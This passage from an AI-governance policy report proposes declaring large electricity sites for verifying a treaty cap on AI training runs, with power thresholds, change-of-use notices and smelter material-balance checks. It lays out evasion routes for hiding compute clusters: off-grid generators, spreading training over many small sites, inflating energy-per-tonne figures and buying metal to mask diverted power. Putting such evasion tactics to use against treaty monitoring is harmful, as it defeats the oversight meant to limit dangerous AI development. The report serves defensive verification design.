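The agreement should also avoid Sanders's phrase "otherwise connected", or define it. The phrase could refer to a private power line, a shared road or a fibre-optic cable. If cables count, twenty data centres of 6 MW each that train one model together would form a single 120 MW site and exceed the threshold. Including them is attractive, but a verifier would first have to know that the cables exist.

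### Power that does not come from the grid

Many large plants generate some of their own electricity. A smelter that takes 350 MW from a power station inside its fence and 150 MW from the grid appears in the grid operator's records as a 150 MW plant, less than a third of its true size. Data centres do this too. When the AI company xAI turned a former appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre in 2024, it brought in gas turbines because the grid connection was too small for its chips.

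More sites will probably get their electricity from outside the public grid. Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Chinese government has given computing facilities priority for direct connections to renewable energy projects. A wind farm with a private line to a data centre may supply it without any of the electricity passing through a public meter.

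The declared capacity should be the combined capacity of the grid connection, any private lines and the generators on the site. Emergency diesel generators are a reasonable exception, since they replace the grid supply when it fails and seldom add to it. Running them continuously would also be hard to hide, because 100 MW of diesel generation, at about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, burns 600,000 litres a day, which would take about twenty tanker lorries to deliver.

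Counting generators means that ordinary power stations must be declared too. A 1,000 MW station draws almost nothing from the grid, but a data centre beside it could use its output before it reached any public line. Including power stations would make the list much longer, but governments know where they are and the entries would take little work.

### Military sites

If military sites were exempt, states would soon use them for whatever they wanted to hide. A state could convert part of a smelter into a data centre, transfer the building to its army and remove it from the declaration. It is safer to make states declare the location and electrical capacity of military sites above the threshold, but let them withhold the building plans and a description of the work. How much access inspectors should have inside these sites is a separate question about secrecy.

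A site's entry should also remain when the site is transferred to the military. The OPCW recommends that states give each factory a permanent code and keep it when the factory changes hands, because a new name or address can otherwise make an old site look like a new one. With such a code, a smelter that became "Storage Depot 12" would still be linked to its earlier declarations.

### What the entry contains

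A smelter's entry would need to be somewhat longer than the short form for an OCPF, mainly because what inspectors are looking for could occupy just one of a dozen buildings. An entry for an invented 500 MW smelter might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site code | 0147, permanent |
| Operator and owner | Example Metals Ltd; owned by Example Holdings |
| Location | Map of the boundary, with coordinates |
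| Stated use | Primary aluminium smelting |
| Supply capacity | 500 MW: grid connection 350 MW, gas-fired station on site 150 MW |
| Peak load last year | 485 MW |
| Electricity used last year | 4,200 GWh: 3,000 from the grid, 1,200 generated on site |
| Output last year | 300,000 tonnes of aluminium |
| Buildings and usual load | Two smelting halls, 460 MW; casting house, 10 MW; anode plant, 8 MW; nine other buildings, 2 MW in total |
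| Tenants above 1 MW | None |
| Computing equipment | Process control and office servers, 0.2 MW; no AI chips |
| Planned changes | None in the next 180 days |

The site is on the list because of its capacity, and inspectors can compare most of the other items with what they find. The line for buildings is the most useful. If the nine minor buildings are declared to use 2 MW in total, a warehouse with a 12 MW cable running into it contradicts the declaration, and an inspector can see the cable without going inside. The consumption and output figures allow a rougher check from a distance. This smelter uses 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of metal, and a much higher figure would need explaining.

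Drafters should ask for specific numbers rather than ranges, because a range of "100 to 500 MW" is wide enough to conceal a very large cluster. The OPCW has states declare quantities of chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules to three significant figures. Under the same rule, the rounding error on a declared load of 480 MW would be at most half a megawatt, about the power used by 400 H100s. Companies may object that competitors could work out their costs from these numbers, so the verifying body would probably have to keep the figures confidential.

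The declaration's line on computing equipment is useful even though a cheating state will fill it in falsely. A state that hides AI chips has to make a false statement to the verifying body, and it cannot later claim that nobody asked about them.

### Notice of a change of use

An accurate entry can become false within weeks, so the agreement must also require operators to report a conversion in advance. xAI said it built its Memphis data centre, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days, about a third of the year between declarations.

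The Chemical Weapons Convention has a suitable rule, but only for its most dangerous class of chemicals. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains that a state must declare a new Schedule 1 facility at least 180 days before it starts operating, and must give the same notice before any change that would alter the facility's original declaration. For the main type of facility, that declaration includes an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams. Before a new facility opens, the state and the OPCW must also agree on how inspections will work.

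The requirements are much looser for less dangerous chemicals. Sites that handle Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals must give only five days' notice of activities missing from their yearly forecast, and the OPCW reports that many of these notices come late. It learns of some activities only from the next yearly declaration or from an inspection. OCPFs, which smelters most resemble, file no advance notice.

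An AI agreement would thus apply the strictest class's rule to its most innocent sites. This is less harsh than it sounds, because a smelter that stays a smelter never has to give notice. The duty affects only the few sites each year that install large computers, and one possible wording is:

> Each party shall notify the verifying body at least 180 days before anyone installs more than 1 MW of computing equipment at a declared site, or begins work to power or cool such equipment there. Each party shall report the closure of a declared site within 30 days.

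One megawatt powers about 800 H100s, so the threshold for declaring computing has to be far below the threshold for declaring a site. Otherwise, a smelter could add a 50 MW data centre without telling anyone. Notice must also come before building work starts, so that inspectors could visit while the hall was empty and see the new cables and cooling go in. The same clause should cover closure, because an empty smelter is easier to convert than a busy one. The OPCW only encourages states to report when a factory stops its declared activities.

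This duty to give notice may matter more than any other part of the rule, because it changes what inspectors have to prove. Suppose they find 10,000 H100s in a smelter's warehouse. If the agreement only limits training, the state can reply that the chips forecast the weather. The inspectors would then have to reconstruct what the chips had computed, using logs that the operator controls and may have erased. A cluster of that size can perform 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, so the evidence could be a small part of a long and mostly innocent record. With a duty to give notice, an unreported conversion is a violation whatever the chips were doing, so inspectors need to show only that the chips are there and that no notice is on file.

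Under a register of AI chips, such as the one in MIRI's draft agreement, the same warehouse would also be a violation, because the state should have registered the chips. The notice requirement gives more time to detect the violation, because chips can arrive by lorry in a few days but the cables, transformers and cooling take months, and under the wording above the violation begins when that work starts.

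The Convention is a poor guide to penalties. If inspectors find an unreported change at a Schedule 1 facility, the OPCW records an "issue requiring further attention" and asks the state to amend its declaration. That may be enough for a laboratory that has bought new equipment, but a state that had secretly converted a smelter to train an AI model would lose little by amending its declaration after the training was finished. An AI agreement would need an immediate consequence, such as requiring the operator to cut power to the new equipment until inspectors have examined it.

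Six months is also a long wait for honest companies. A bitcoin miner with an offer from an AI firm could lose the contract to a competitor whose building was already a data centre. The verifying body could shorten the wait for owners who let inspectors watch the work, since the wait is meant to let inspectors see the site before the chips run.

Some conversions will be under way when the agreement takes effect. The OPCW faced this problem in June 2020, when new chemicals were added to Schedule 1 and some declared facilities were already working with them. It let those facilities continue, rather than stop for 180 days, as long as their governments amended their declarations by 2 October. The AI agreement's drafters could copy this for small conversions, but a four-month grace period for large ones would encourage states to start as many as possible just before the deadline.

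### Registers of large energy users

Several governments already make companies report their energy use whatever they produce, so they would not have to build their lists from nothing. China's reporting rule is the most relevant, because so much of the world's heavy industry is there. The country's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, sets out the rule in *Administrative measures for energy conservation in key energy consumers (Revision of 2018)* (2018). An organisation is a "key energy consumer" if it uses at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, and officials can also designate those that use between 5,000 and 10,000 tonnes. The rule makes no distinction between industries.

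A threshold of ten thousand tonnes of coal equivalent a year equals a continuous electricity draw of 9.3 MW. If officials instead count the coal burned to generate the electricity, at about 40 per cent efficiency, the threshold is less than 4 MW. Either threshold would cover every smelter and most sizeable data centres.

The register has grown along with its scope. It began in 2006 with 1,008 enterprises in nine industries, according to the International Energy Agency's case study *China: Top – 100 – 1 000 – 10 000 Initiative*. Its successor also covered hotels, ports and universities. The National Development and Reform Commission's *万家企业节能低碳行动实施方案* (2011) gave a preliminary count for the successor of about 17,000 organisations in 2010, which used more than 60 per cent of the country's energy. In Shanghai alone, 930 organisations used at least 5,000 tonnes of coal equivalent in 2025, according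 to the Shanghai Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *关于组织开展2025年度上海市重点单位报送能源利用状况报告…的通知* (2026). Only 16 of them used more than 500,000 tonnes, equivalent to about 465 MW.

Each organisation must meter its energy use and file a yearly report. Local officials review the reports and select organisations with poor data for inspection. The 2018 measures also require organisations to set up online monitoring of their energy use. The fine for failing to report, or reporting falsely, and then ignoring an order to correct this is at most 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000. That may be enough for a factory with nothing to hide, but it would probably not deter a company hiding 10,000 H100s, which cost over $300 million at 2025 prices.

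A more basic limitation of the register for this purpose is that it counts legal entities, not sites. The Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *2024年北京市重点用能单位名单* lists the local McDonald's and KFC companies, a large hospital and Tianyi Cloud, a cloud-computing company, among organisations above 10,000 tonnes. No single McDonald's restaurant uses anywhere near 9 MW. The list gives each organisation's district and a broad band of energy use, so a reader cannot tell whether Tianyi Cloud runs one huge data centre or twenty modest ones.

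The European Union and Japan have comparable laws. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive obliges companies that use more than 85 terajoules a year, equivalent to a constant 2.7 MW, to run a formal energy management system. Japan's energy conservation law starts at the equivalent of 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil a year, or about 1.8 MW. The Japanese law is a better model in one respect, because it designates individual factories as well as the companies that own them.

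All these laws count fuel as well as electricity, so a brickworks that burns gas can exceed the limit even if its grid connection is too small to power a few hundred chips. The laws also measure what an organisation has used, so they eventually stop covering a closed smelter. Officials preparing a first declaration could start with the registered companies, ask each one for its sites and the capacity of every connection, and then ask the grid operators for a list of idle plants.

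China's energy inspection programme now covers both heavy industry and computing under the same domestic powers. In May 2026, the industry ministry listed computing facilities alongside steel and cement in its yearly inspection plan, Dialogue Earth reports. The inspectors check efficiency and emissions, not what the chips compute.

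## Choosing the power threshold

Lowering the threshold means that owners must declare more sites, and it reduces how much electricity a site can use without being declared. To choose a threshold, drafters need to know roughly how many factories, mines and data centres each option would cover. They also need to know how large a model someone could train at a site just below the threshold if all its electricity went to AI chips.

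### How many sites each threshold would catch

Drafters can calculate the maximum number of 100 MW industrial sites without a list of plants, by dividing industry's total load by 100 MW. Industry used 40 exajoules of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook 2025*. That is about 11,100 terawatt-hours (TWh), or an average load of 1,270 gigawatts (GW).

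The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* reports that the world's electricity use grew by 3 per cent in 2025 and forecasts growth of 3.6 per cent for 2026. If industry's use has grown at the same rate, its load is now about 1,350 GW. Energy for Growth Hub's *Chart of the Day* (2025) puts industry's share of the world's electricity use at 42 per cent. Applying that share to the 28,600 TWh used in 2025 gives a similar average load of 1,370 GW.

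If industry draws an average of 1,350 GW in total, at most 13,500 industrial sites could average 100 MW, and at most 135,000 could average 10 MW. The real numbers must be far lower, because a 500 MW smelter uses as much as five 100 MW sites, and small factories below the threshold use much of the rest.

In a few industries, the number of large plants can be estimated from output. The world made 113 million tonnes of aluminium in 2024, according to the IEA. Making all of it at 14 megawatt-hours a tonne would take 180 GW, enough for 360 smelters of 500 MW. Part of the output is recycled metal, which needs much less electricity, so there are probably somewhat over 200 smelters of that size. Electric-arc furnaces make a little under 30 per cent of the world's 1,880 million tonnes of steel and use roughly half a megawatt-hour a tonne. They average about 31 GW in total, so at most 310 of these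 steelworks could average 100 MW. Chlorine plants make roughly 90 million tonnes a year at 2.5 megawatt-hours a tonne, so at most 260 of them could average 100 MW.

Chip factories, paper mills, mines and other chemical works vary too much in size for this method. Shanghai's energy register gives a rough idea of the spread. It lists 930 organisations above 5,000 tonnes of coal equivalent and 16 above 500,000, so the count falls by an average factor of about 7.6 for each tenfold increase in the limit.

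If industry everywhere follows this pattern, from workshops drawing 10 kW to plants drawing 2,000 MW, its average load of 1,350 GW would include about 1,500 sites above 100 MW and 13,000 above 10 MW. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Shanghai's register counts fuel as well as electricity and lists companies rather than sites, so it probably exaggerates the number of large sites. But the declaration would go by connection capacity, which is higher than average load, so more sites would exceed a given threshold. For example, a steelworks that makes a million tonnes a year averages only 57 MW, but its furnace may draw more than 100 MW during a melt.

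About half of these sites would be in China. The IEA's *Entering the Age of Electricity* puts industry's share of electricity use at roughly 60 per cent in China, compared with an average of 32 per cent in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that China used more than 9,500 TWh in 2025, so at a 60 per cent share its industry draws about 650 GW on average. A low threshold would therefore give Chinese officials far more work than officials in any other country, and China's negotiators would probably press for a higher one.

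### Data centres, crypto-mines and power stations

Data centres come on top of the industrial sites. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, before most of the present building boom, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and warned that they had probably missed some corporate and Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* predicts that AI data centres in the United States alone will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, up from about 5 GW at the time of the forecast.

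Thirty gigawatts could supply at most 3,000 sites of 10 MW or 300 sites of 100 MW. The real numbers will be smaller, because companies are concentrating their chips in a few very large sites, the largest of which would need 3.3 GW. A reasonable guess is that the world has 1,000 to 4,000 data centres above 10 MW and a few hundred above 100 MW.

Crypto-mines would add little to the length of the list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average mine could draw 75 MW and the largest 500 MW. Even if the rest of the world has twice as many, crypto-mines would make up only about 3 per cent of a list with a 10 MW threshold. But they deserve disproportionate attention, because the American mines together have enough power for 8.5 million H100s,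 in buildings already designed for computers.

Power stations would lengthen the list far more if generators count towards a site's capacity. The world had 10,249 GW of generating and storage capacity in 2024, over seven times the average load of industry, so at most about 100,000 stations could reach a 100 MW threshold. About a third of the capacity is wind and solar, much of it in fields with no building large enough for a data centre. A separate list giving only each power station's location and capacity would be simpler.

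Excluding power stations, a 10 MW threshold would cover roughly 15,000 sites, about three times as many as the OPCW has on its industrial lists. A 100 MW threshold would cover about 2,000.

### What fits below the threshold

A site just under a 10 MW threshold could run about 8,300 H100s at 1.2 kW each. An H100 can perform 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to the hardware tables that Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of this speed. The site then performs:

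8,300 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that rate, it would take about 300,000 seconds, or three and a half days, to reach 10^24 FLOP, five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, and almost ten years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and shows the results alongside the number of industrial sites.

| Threshold | Industrial sites: upper limit | Industrial sites: rough estimate | H100s just below it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
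|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 13,500 | 1,500 | 83,000 | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 1 year |
| 50 MW | 27,000 | 3,000 | 42,000 | 17 hours | 7 days | 1.9 years |
| 20 MW | 67,500 | 7,000 | 17,000 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 4.8 years |
| 10 MW | 135,000 | 13,000 | 8,300 | 3.5 days | 5 weeks | 9.6 years |
| 1 MW | 1,350,000 | 100,000 | 830 | 5 weeks | 1 year | 96 years |

Cutting the threshold to a tenth makes a violation at an undeclared site take ten times as long, and the list grows about eightfold. No row is obviously best. The relevant delay could be five weeks or ten years, depending on the cap, which is the largest training run the agreement allows.

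A determined violator could also train a model 2.5 times as fast as in the table if it used the 8-bit arithmetic and achieved the 50 per cent utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume.

Newer chips also let a violator do more computing with the same power. Nvidia's standard rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, draws over 100 kW, according to Epoch AI. In Rahman's tables, the rack performs 162 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, as much as 164 H100s, which would need 196 kW. So the rack does up to twice as much computing per watt as H100s. The true gain is somewhat smaller, because the rack draws more than 100 kW and that figure excludes cooling equipment outside the rack.

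With Blackwell racks, 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, the 10 MW site would reach 10^27 FLOP in about two years instead of ten, and 10^24 FLOP in 17 hours. Drafters should use these faster times, since a cheating state would have no reason to choose older chips or slower arithmetic.

### Matching the threshold to the training cap

Even a patient violator has reason to finish within a certain time. If chips and methods are improving, someone who starts later with better ones will overtake a very long training run. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

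longest run in years = 1 ÷ (growth in computing per dollar + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. At recent rates, computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, software efficiency by 3 and spending by 3.5. The three logarithms add up to 2.67, which makes the limit about four and a half months. Under a strict agreement that slowed growth to 6 per cent a year for computing per dollar, 50 per cent for software efficiency and 3 per cent for spending, the limit would be about two years.

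It is safer to assume that a violator's training run could last two years, because the agreement would slow the competition that makes long runs pointless. Assuming four and a half months would allow a power threshold more than five times as high, but that assumption holds only if the violator is still racing other developers. A state might well stop before two years, though, because a longer run gives whistleblowers and foreign intelligence services more time to expose it.

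Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare the caps in eight proposals, four of which give numbers. MIRI's draft is the strictest, banning runs above 10^24 FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to build the means to pause AI development, would ban runs above 10^25. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, both set the ban at 10^27 and require licensing from 10^25. The next table gives the highest power threshold that would stop an undeclared site from breaking each cap within two years.

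| Cap on a training run | Who proposes a ban at this level | Threshold needed: H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | Threshold needed: Blackwell, 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 0.05 MW | 0.01 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 0.5 MW | 0.1 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | None of the four | 5 MW | 1 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 50 MW | 10 MW |

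A 10 MW threshold therefore suits an agreement that allows training up to 10^27 FLOP, about twice what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4. It is too high for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which would need a threshold of 10 to 50 kW. That is the load of a large shop, and no state could declare every site of that size.

The middle of the range matters because existing laws set thresholds there. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 regulates developers who train above 10^26, as Rahman notes. These laws regulate training rather than ban it, but negotiators might well start from numbers that companies already know. With current chips, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would require a power threshold of 1 MW, which would put more than 100,000 sites on the list.

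Two of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster may compute, and drafters can convert such a limit into megawatts without guessing how long a run would last. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre would ban those above 10^20. These limits correspond to 12 MW and 120 MW with H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and to about 6 MW and 60 MW with Blackwell racks. A 10 MW threshold would therefore be too high to enforce the stricter limit on Blackwell clusters.

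A 10 MW threshold would still be useful under a strict cap, because it would keep a violator from hiding a 500 MW cluster at an undeclared site. A 10 MW cluster does only a fiftieth as much computing. But under a cap of 10^24 or 10^25, the agreement would have to rely mainly on finding the chips, with the list of large sites as a backup.

### How quickly the threshold would go out of date

A fixed threshold in megawatts becomes less useful as chips become more efficient. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 120 MW. If computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, an equally powerful cluster would need 29 MW after three years of progress and 11 MW after five. Such a cluster built from Blackwell racks could already need as little as 61 MW, so a 100 MW threshold could miss a cluster as powerful as the one that trained Grok 4.

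The rate is uncertain. Blackwell racks reached customers about two years after the H100. Growth of 1.6 times a year would have produced a gain of about 2.6 times over that period, but the actual gain was at most 2 times, or about 1.4 times a year. One generation of chips is weak evidence, and the comparison leaves out Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which developers may learn to use for more of their training. At 1.4 times a year, the 120 MW cluster would need 44 MW after three years and 22 MW after five.

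To keep the computing available at an undeclared site from doubling, the verifying body would have to halve the threshold every 18 months at the faster rate, or about every two years at the slower one. Asking governments to renegotiate it each time would be a mistake, because any state with a lot of industry could block the change. The agreement could instead fix the amount of computing and let the megawatts follow:

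> The threshold load shall be the power needed to run 16,000 H100-equivalents of the most energy-efficient AI chip in production. The verifying body shall recalculate the threshold each year and give parties twelve months' notice of any reduction.

Sixteen thousand H100-equivalents can perform about 10^27 FLOP in two years, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation. Blackwell racks with that much computing capacity need about 10 MW. If an agreement's cap were 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 1,600 H100-equivalents instead.

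This formula keeps the rule effective, but the list of sites grows with every revision. If computing per watt grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, the threshold would fall from 10 MW to 1 MW in about five years, and the number of industrial sites above it would rise from 13,000 to 100,000. At a factor of 1.4, the fall would take almost seven years. The rule would work for much longer if the agreement also slowed chip development. If computing per watt grew by only 6 per cent a year, the rate that Rahman assumes for computing per dollar under a strict agreement, the same fall would take 40 years.

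Better training methods could force the threshold down even faster. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer FLOP to train a model of a given ability, so governments that want to prevent dangerous models must keep lowering the cap. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of this progress ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to 10^26 after about two years at the low end of that range, or about seven months at the high end. Each tenfold cut in the cap requires a tenfold cut in the power threshold, on top of any cut for more efficient chips.

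Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold development back for more than a few months. That is a lot to add to a rule about reporting electricity connections, but the arithmetic supports him, at least for agreements meant to last. If software improves by 50 per cent a year, the figure Rahman uses for a world with restricted research, governments would need to cut the cap tenfold only every five or six years.

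### Where power use stops distinguishing sites

A threshold is also little use if foreign governments cannot tell when a state has left sites off its list. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how well power monitoring identifies data centres of different sizes. They considered what an analyst could see in a utility's records, and looked for loads that are high, continuous and almost the same day and night. They assumed about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, slightly less than the 1.2 kW this report uses.

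| Size of cluster | Load | Other sites with a similar load |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, crypto-mines, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Hospitals, hotels, large supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Millions of mid-sized businesses in the United States alone |

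A 10 MW load stands out in a utility's records, but a 1 MW load does not. Even at 10 MW, the size of the load doesn't show whether the site makes paper or trains AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computing, finding hidden computing is the first part of verification to fail.

The result at 10 MW is a good argument for a use-neutral declaration. At that size, a load has too many possible innocent explanations for the analyst. A declaration would replace these with a list of named sites that inspectors can visit, and a 12 MW load missing from the list would itself be a violation.

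At 1 MW the argument is much weaker. The list would include many hospitals and supermarkets, and a missing entry would be hard to notice among 100,000. Many governments would probably leave out a few dozen sites by mistake, and nobody could tell these omissions from deliberate ones.

10 MW is close to the lowest threshold that outsiders could enforce, but the figure is uncertain. The 10 MW limit for satellites, which Koopmanschap and Barten combine with power monitoring, comes from one program for recognising data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it gives little evidence about whether the program would find one of 5 or 8 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public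 data.

The same limit is too optimistic if the owner is trying to hide a cluster. An owner who generates electricity on site, off the grid, leaves no record with a utility. With active concealment, they say, verifiers cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which draw between 10 and 100 MW. A list of large sites would help verifiers find clusters hidden inside a declared plant, but not those in a new, unreported building with its own gas supply.

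### Many small sites

A violator can stay below any per-site threshold by spreading a run over many sites, as in Scher and Thiergart's example of 20 data centres. Developers used to avoid splitting runs because the chips had to exchange results constantly, and connections between cities are far slower than those inside a building. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer and send less data each time. Rahman found by simulation that training spread over many sites, each too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, could exceed every existing or proposed training cap, although at a higher cost.

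The largest published run with the simulated methods took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of MIRI's cap, so the simulation's results for runs hundreds of times larger are extrapolations. Epoch AI expects companies to keep training mostly at single sites for the next two years, since the sites they are building are large enough, but this forecast is about companies that have no reason to hide their training. Scher and Thiergart expect that if an agreement banned large training runs, violators would turn to distributed training to avoid detection, and that verifiers might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

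*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the tactic to splitting a bank deposit into amounts too small for the bank to report. It also warns that if distributed training keeps improving, within a decade outsiders could lose the ability to detect leading training runs by their physical traces. It cites a more radical objection from a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing. A power rule avoids the worst of this objection because it requires only a list of large sites and does not govern what computers do, but it gives no protection against the computing Mueller has in mind.

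Lowering the threshold is a poor answer. If it fell from 10 MW to 1 MW, a violator would need ten times as many sites for the same run, and would have to find those sites and trust more people. But inspectors would have a list eight times as long to check. Barnett considers the same remedy for chip registers and warns that lower limits make tracking harder and more intrusive. He suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters instead, since large models need a lot of it. That would help an agreement that counts chips, but a list of electricity connections doesn't show how much memory a site has.

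A better addition would be a second threshold for owners. Any company whose computing sites together can draw more than 10 MW would have to declare all of them, however small each one is. China's energy register, which counts organisations, already works roughly like this, and officials elsewhere could build such a list from electricity bills. The second threshold would apply only to computing, so supermarket chains would stay off the list. It would catch a company that spread its chips over twenty buildings in its own name. But a government running a secret programme could give each building to a different owner, and inspectors would then have to link the buildings by other means.

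## Checking declarations against production, grid and satellite records

A state that lists all its large sites can still lie about what happens inside them. The verifying body can catch some of these lies without a visit by comparing the electricity a site uses with the goods it makes and with satellite images. The method suits smelters best, because they use a fairly predictable amount of electricity per tonne of metal, and the metal is heavy and has to leave by ship, train or lorry.

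### A smelter's electricity and its metal

A smelter makes aluminium by passing a strong current through alumina, the oxide of aluminium, in long rows of pots. Oxygen from the alumina burns away the carbon blocks, called anodes, that bring in the current. Each tonne of metal takes roughly fixed amounts of electricity, alumina and carbon, so an analyst who knows one of these quantities can estimate the others, a method called a material balance.

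A smelter that draws 500 MW all year uses 4.38 million megawatt-hours (MWh). At 14 MWh a tonne, its output should be:

4,380,000 MWh ÷ 14 MWh per tonne ≈ 313,000 tonnes of aluminium

The chemistry requires at least 1,889 kg of alumina for each tonne of aluminium, according to the International Aluminium Institute's *Life Cycle Inventory Data and Environmental Metrics for the Primary Aluminium Industry* (2022). To make about 313,000 tonnes of metal, the smelter would therefore need at least 591,000 tonnes of alumina, or about 600,000 after small losses. The institute's *Aluminium Carbon Footprint FAQs* gives a rule of thumb of 2 tonnes of alumina per tonne of metal, which raises the estimate to 626,000 tonnes. The smelter would also use about 156,000 tonnes of carbon at the industry average of 500 kg of anodes per tonne of metal.

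These quantities are hard to fake completely. Six hundred thousand tonnes of alumina fills twelve 50,000-tonne ships, and if it is imported, the exporting country has its own record of the shipments. The check is weaker in China, which made 54 per cent of the world's alumina in 2019 and can supply its smelters by rail.

The figure of 14 MWh a tonne is a round number for a whole site. Published averages are lower, but they leave out part of the site. Fastmarkets' *LME WEEK 2016* (2016) gives the International Aluminium Institute's averages for 2015 as 12.9 MWh a tonne in China and 13.4 MWh worldwide. The institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* explains that its broader measure counts the pots, the equipment that converts their current and the pollution controls, but excludes casting and anode-making. The invented smelter whose declaration appears above uses 13.4 MWh a tonne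 in its smelting halls and 14 MWh across the whole site. An analyst who compared one figure with the other would find 20 MW missing even if the declaration were accurate.

Metal shipments can also overstate a smelter's own production, because smelters often melt purchased ingots and scrap together with their own liquid aluminium. In the institute's 2019 survey, this "cold metal" made up about 7 per cent of casting-house output. If the 500 MW smelter ships 313,000 tonnes but bought 7 per cent of it, its pots needed only 465 MW, leaving 35 MW for something else. Buying metal to cover a diversion would cost the owner little, since it can be resold as the smelter's own output.

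The alumina record guards against this trick, because purchased metal needs no alumina. The verifying body should therefore ask for the weight of liquid metal taken from the pots, not just the weight of ingots leaving the plant, and check it against deliveries of alumina and anodes.

### How much an error of 5 per cent hides

No balance is exact. *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025* (Hasanbeigi and Springer, 2025) lists reasons why energy use per tonne differs between countries, including the age of the plants, the type of anode, how close to full load they run, and what each country counts. Alumina also sits in silos for weeks, so deliveries in a given month may not match use. If the verifying body can predict a 500 MW smelter's electricity use only to within 5 per cent, 25 MW could go unnoticed, enough to run about 21,000 H100s at 1.2 kW each.

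The next table shows how the hidden load changes with the error. The training times assume H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed.

| Error in the balance | Power that could go unnoticed | H100s it could run | Aluminium not made in a year | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 MW | 4,200 | 3,100 tonnes | 10 weeks |
| 2% | 10 MW | 8,300 | 6,300 tonnes | 5 weeks |
| 5% | 25 MW | 21,000 | 15,600 tonnes | 2 weeks |
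| 15% | 75 MW | 62,500 | 46,900 tonnes | 5 days |

The last row comes from the industry's own practice. When the International Aluminium Institute collected its 2019 data, it queried figures that differed by more than 15 per cent from the 2015 survey, or that had changed a lot at a single plant. That is reasonable for a study of environmental impact, where an odd number is probably a typing error, but an arms-control body would need a much narrower band.

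A 5 per cent error in the balance at a 500 MW smelter would leave a gap of 25 MW, two and a half times the 10 MW threshold for declaring a site. With Blackwell racks, 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, 25 MW would be enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months. Reducing the gap to 10 MW would require a balance accurate to within 2 per cent.

A state could also widen the gap on purpose. If a smelter needs 13.3 MWh a tonne and its owner declares 14, the records will still balance, but 25 MW will be available for other uses. National or regional averages cannot reveal this, so the verifying body would have to establish each plant's consumption per tonne early on, ideally by watching the plant run and taking its own readings. It could then look for changes at that plant. The company should know the true figure accurately, because electricity is one of its largest costs.

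The public statistics would not help much with this. They rest on voluntary reports, and the institute publishes them only as regional totals to avoid revealing any company's data. Before 2019, these surveys contained no energy data from individual Chinese plants, although China made more than half the world's aluminium. An agreement would have to require data from each plant.

More frequent reporting by the state would make short computing runs easier to detect. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for twelve days uses about 35,000 MWh, enough to make 2,500 tonnes of aluminium. That is 0.8 per cent of the smelter's yearly output, too little to notice, but more than 9 per cent of its monthly output. Monthly figures for electricity and liquid metal would reveal the run, and alumina figures would provide a slower check over the year.

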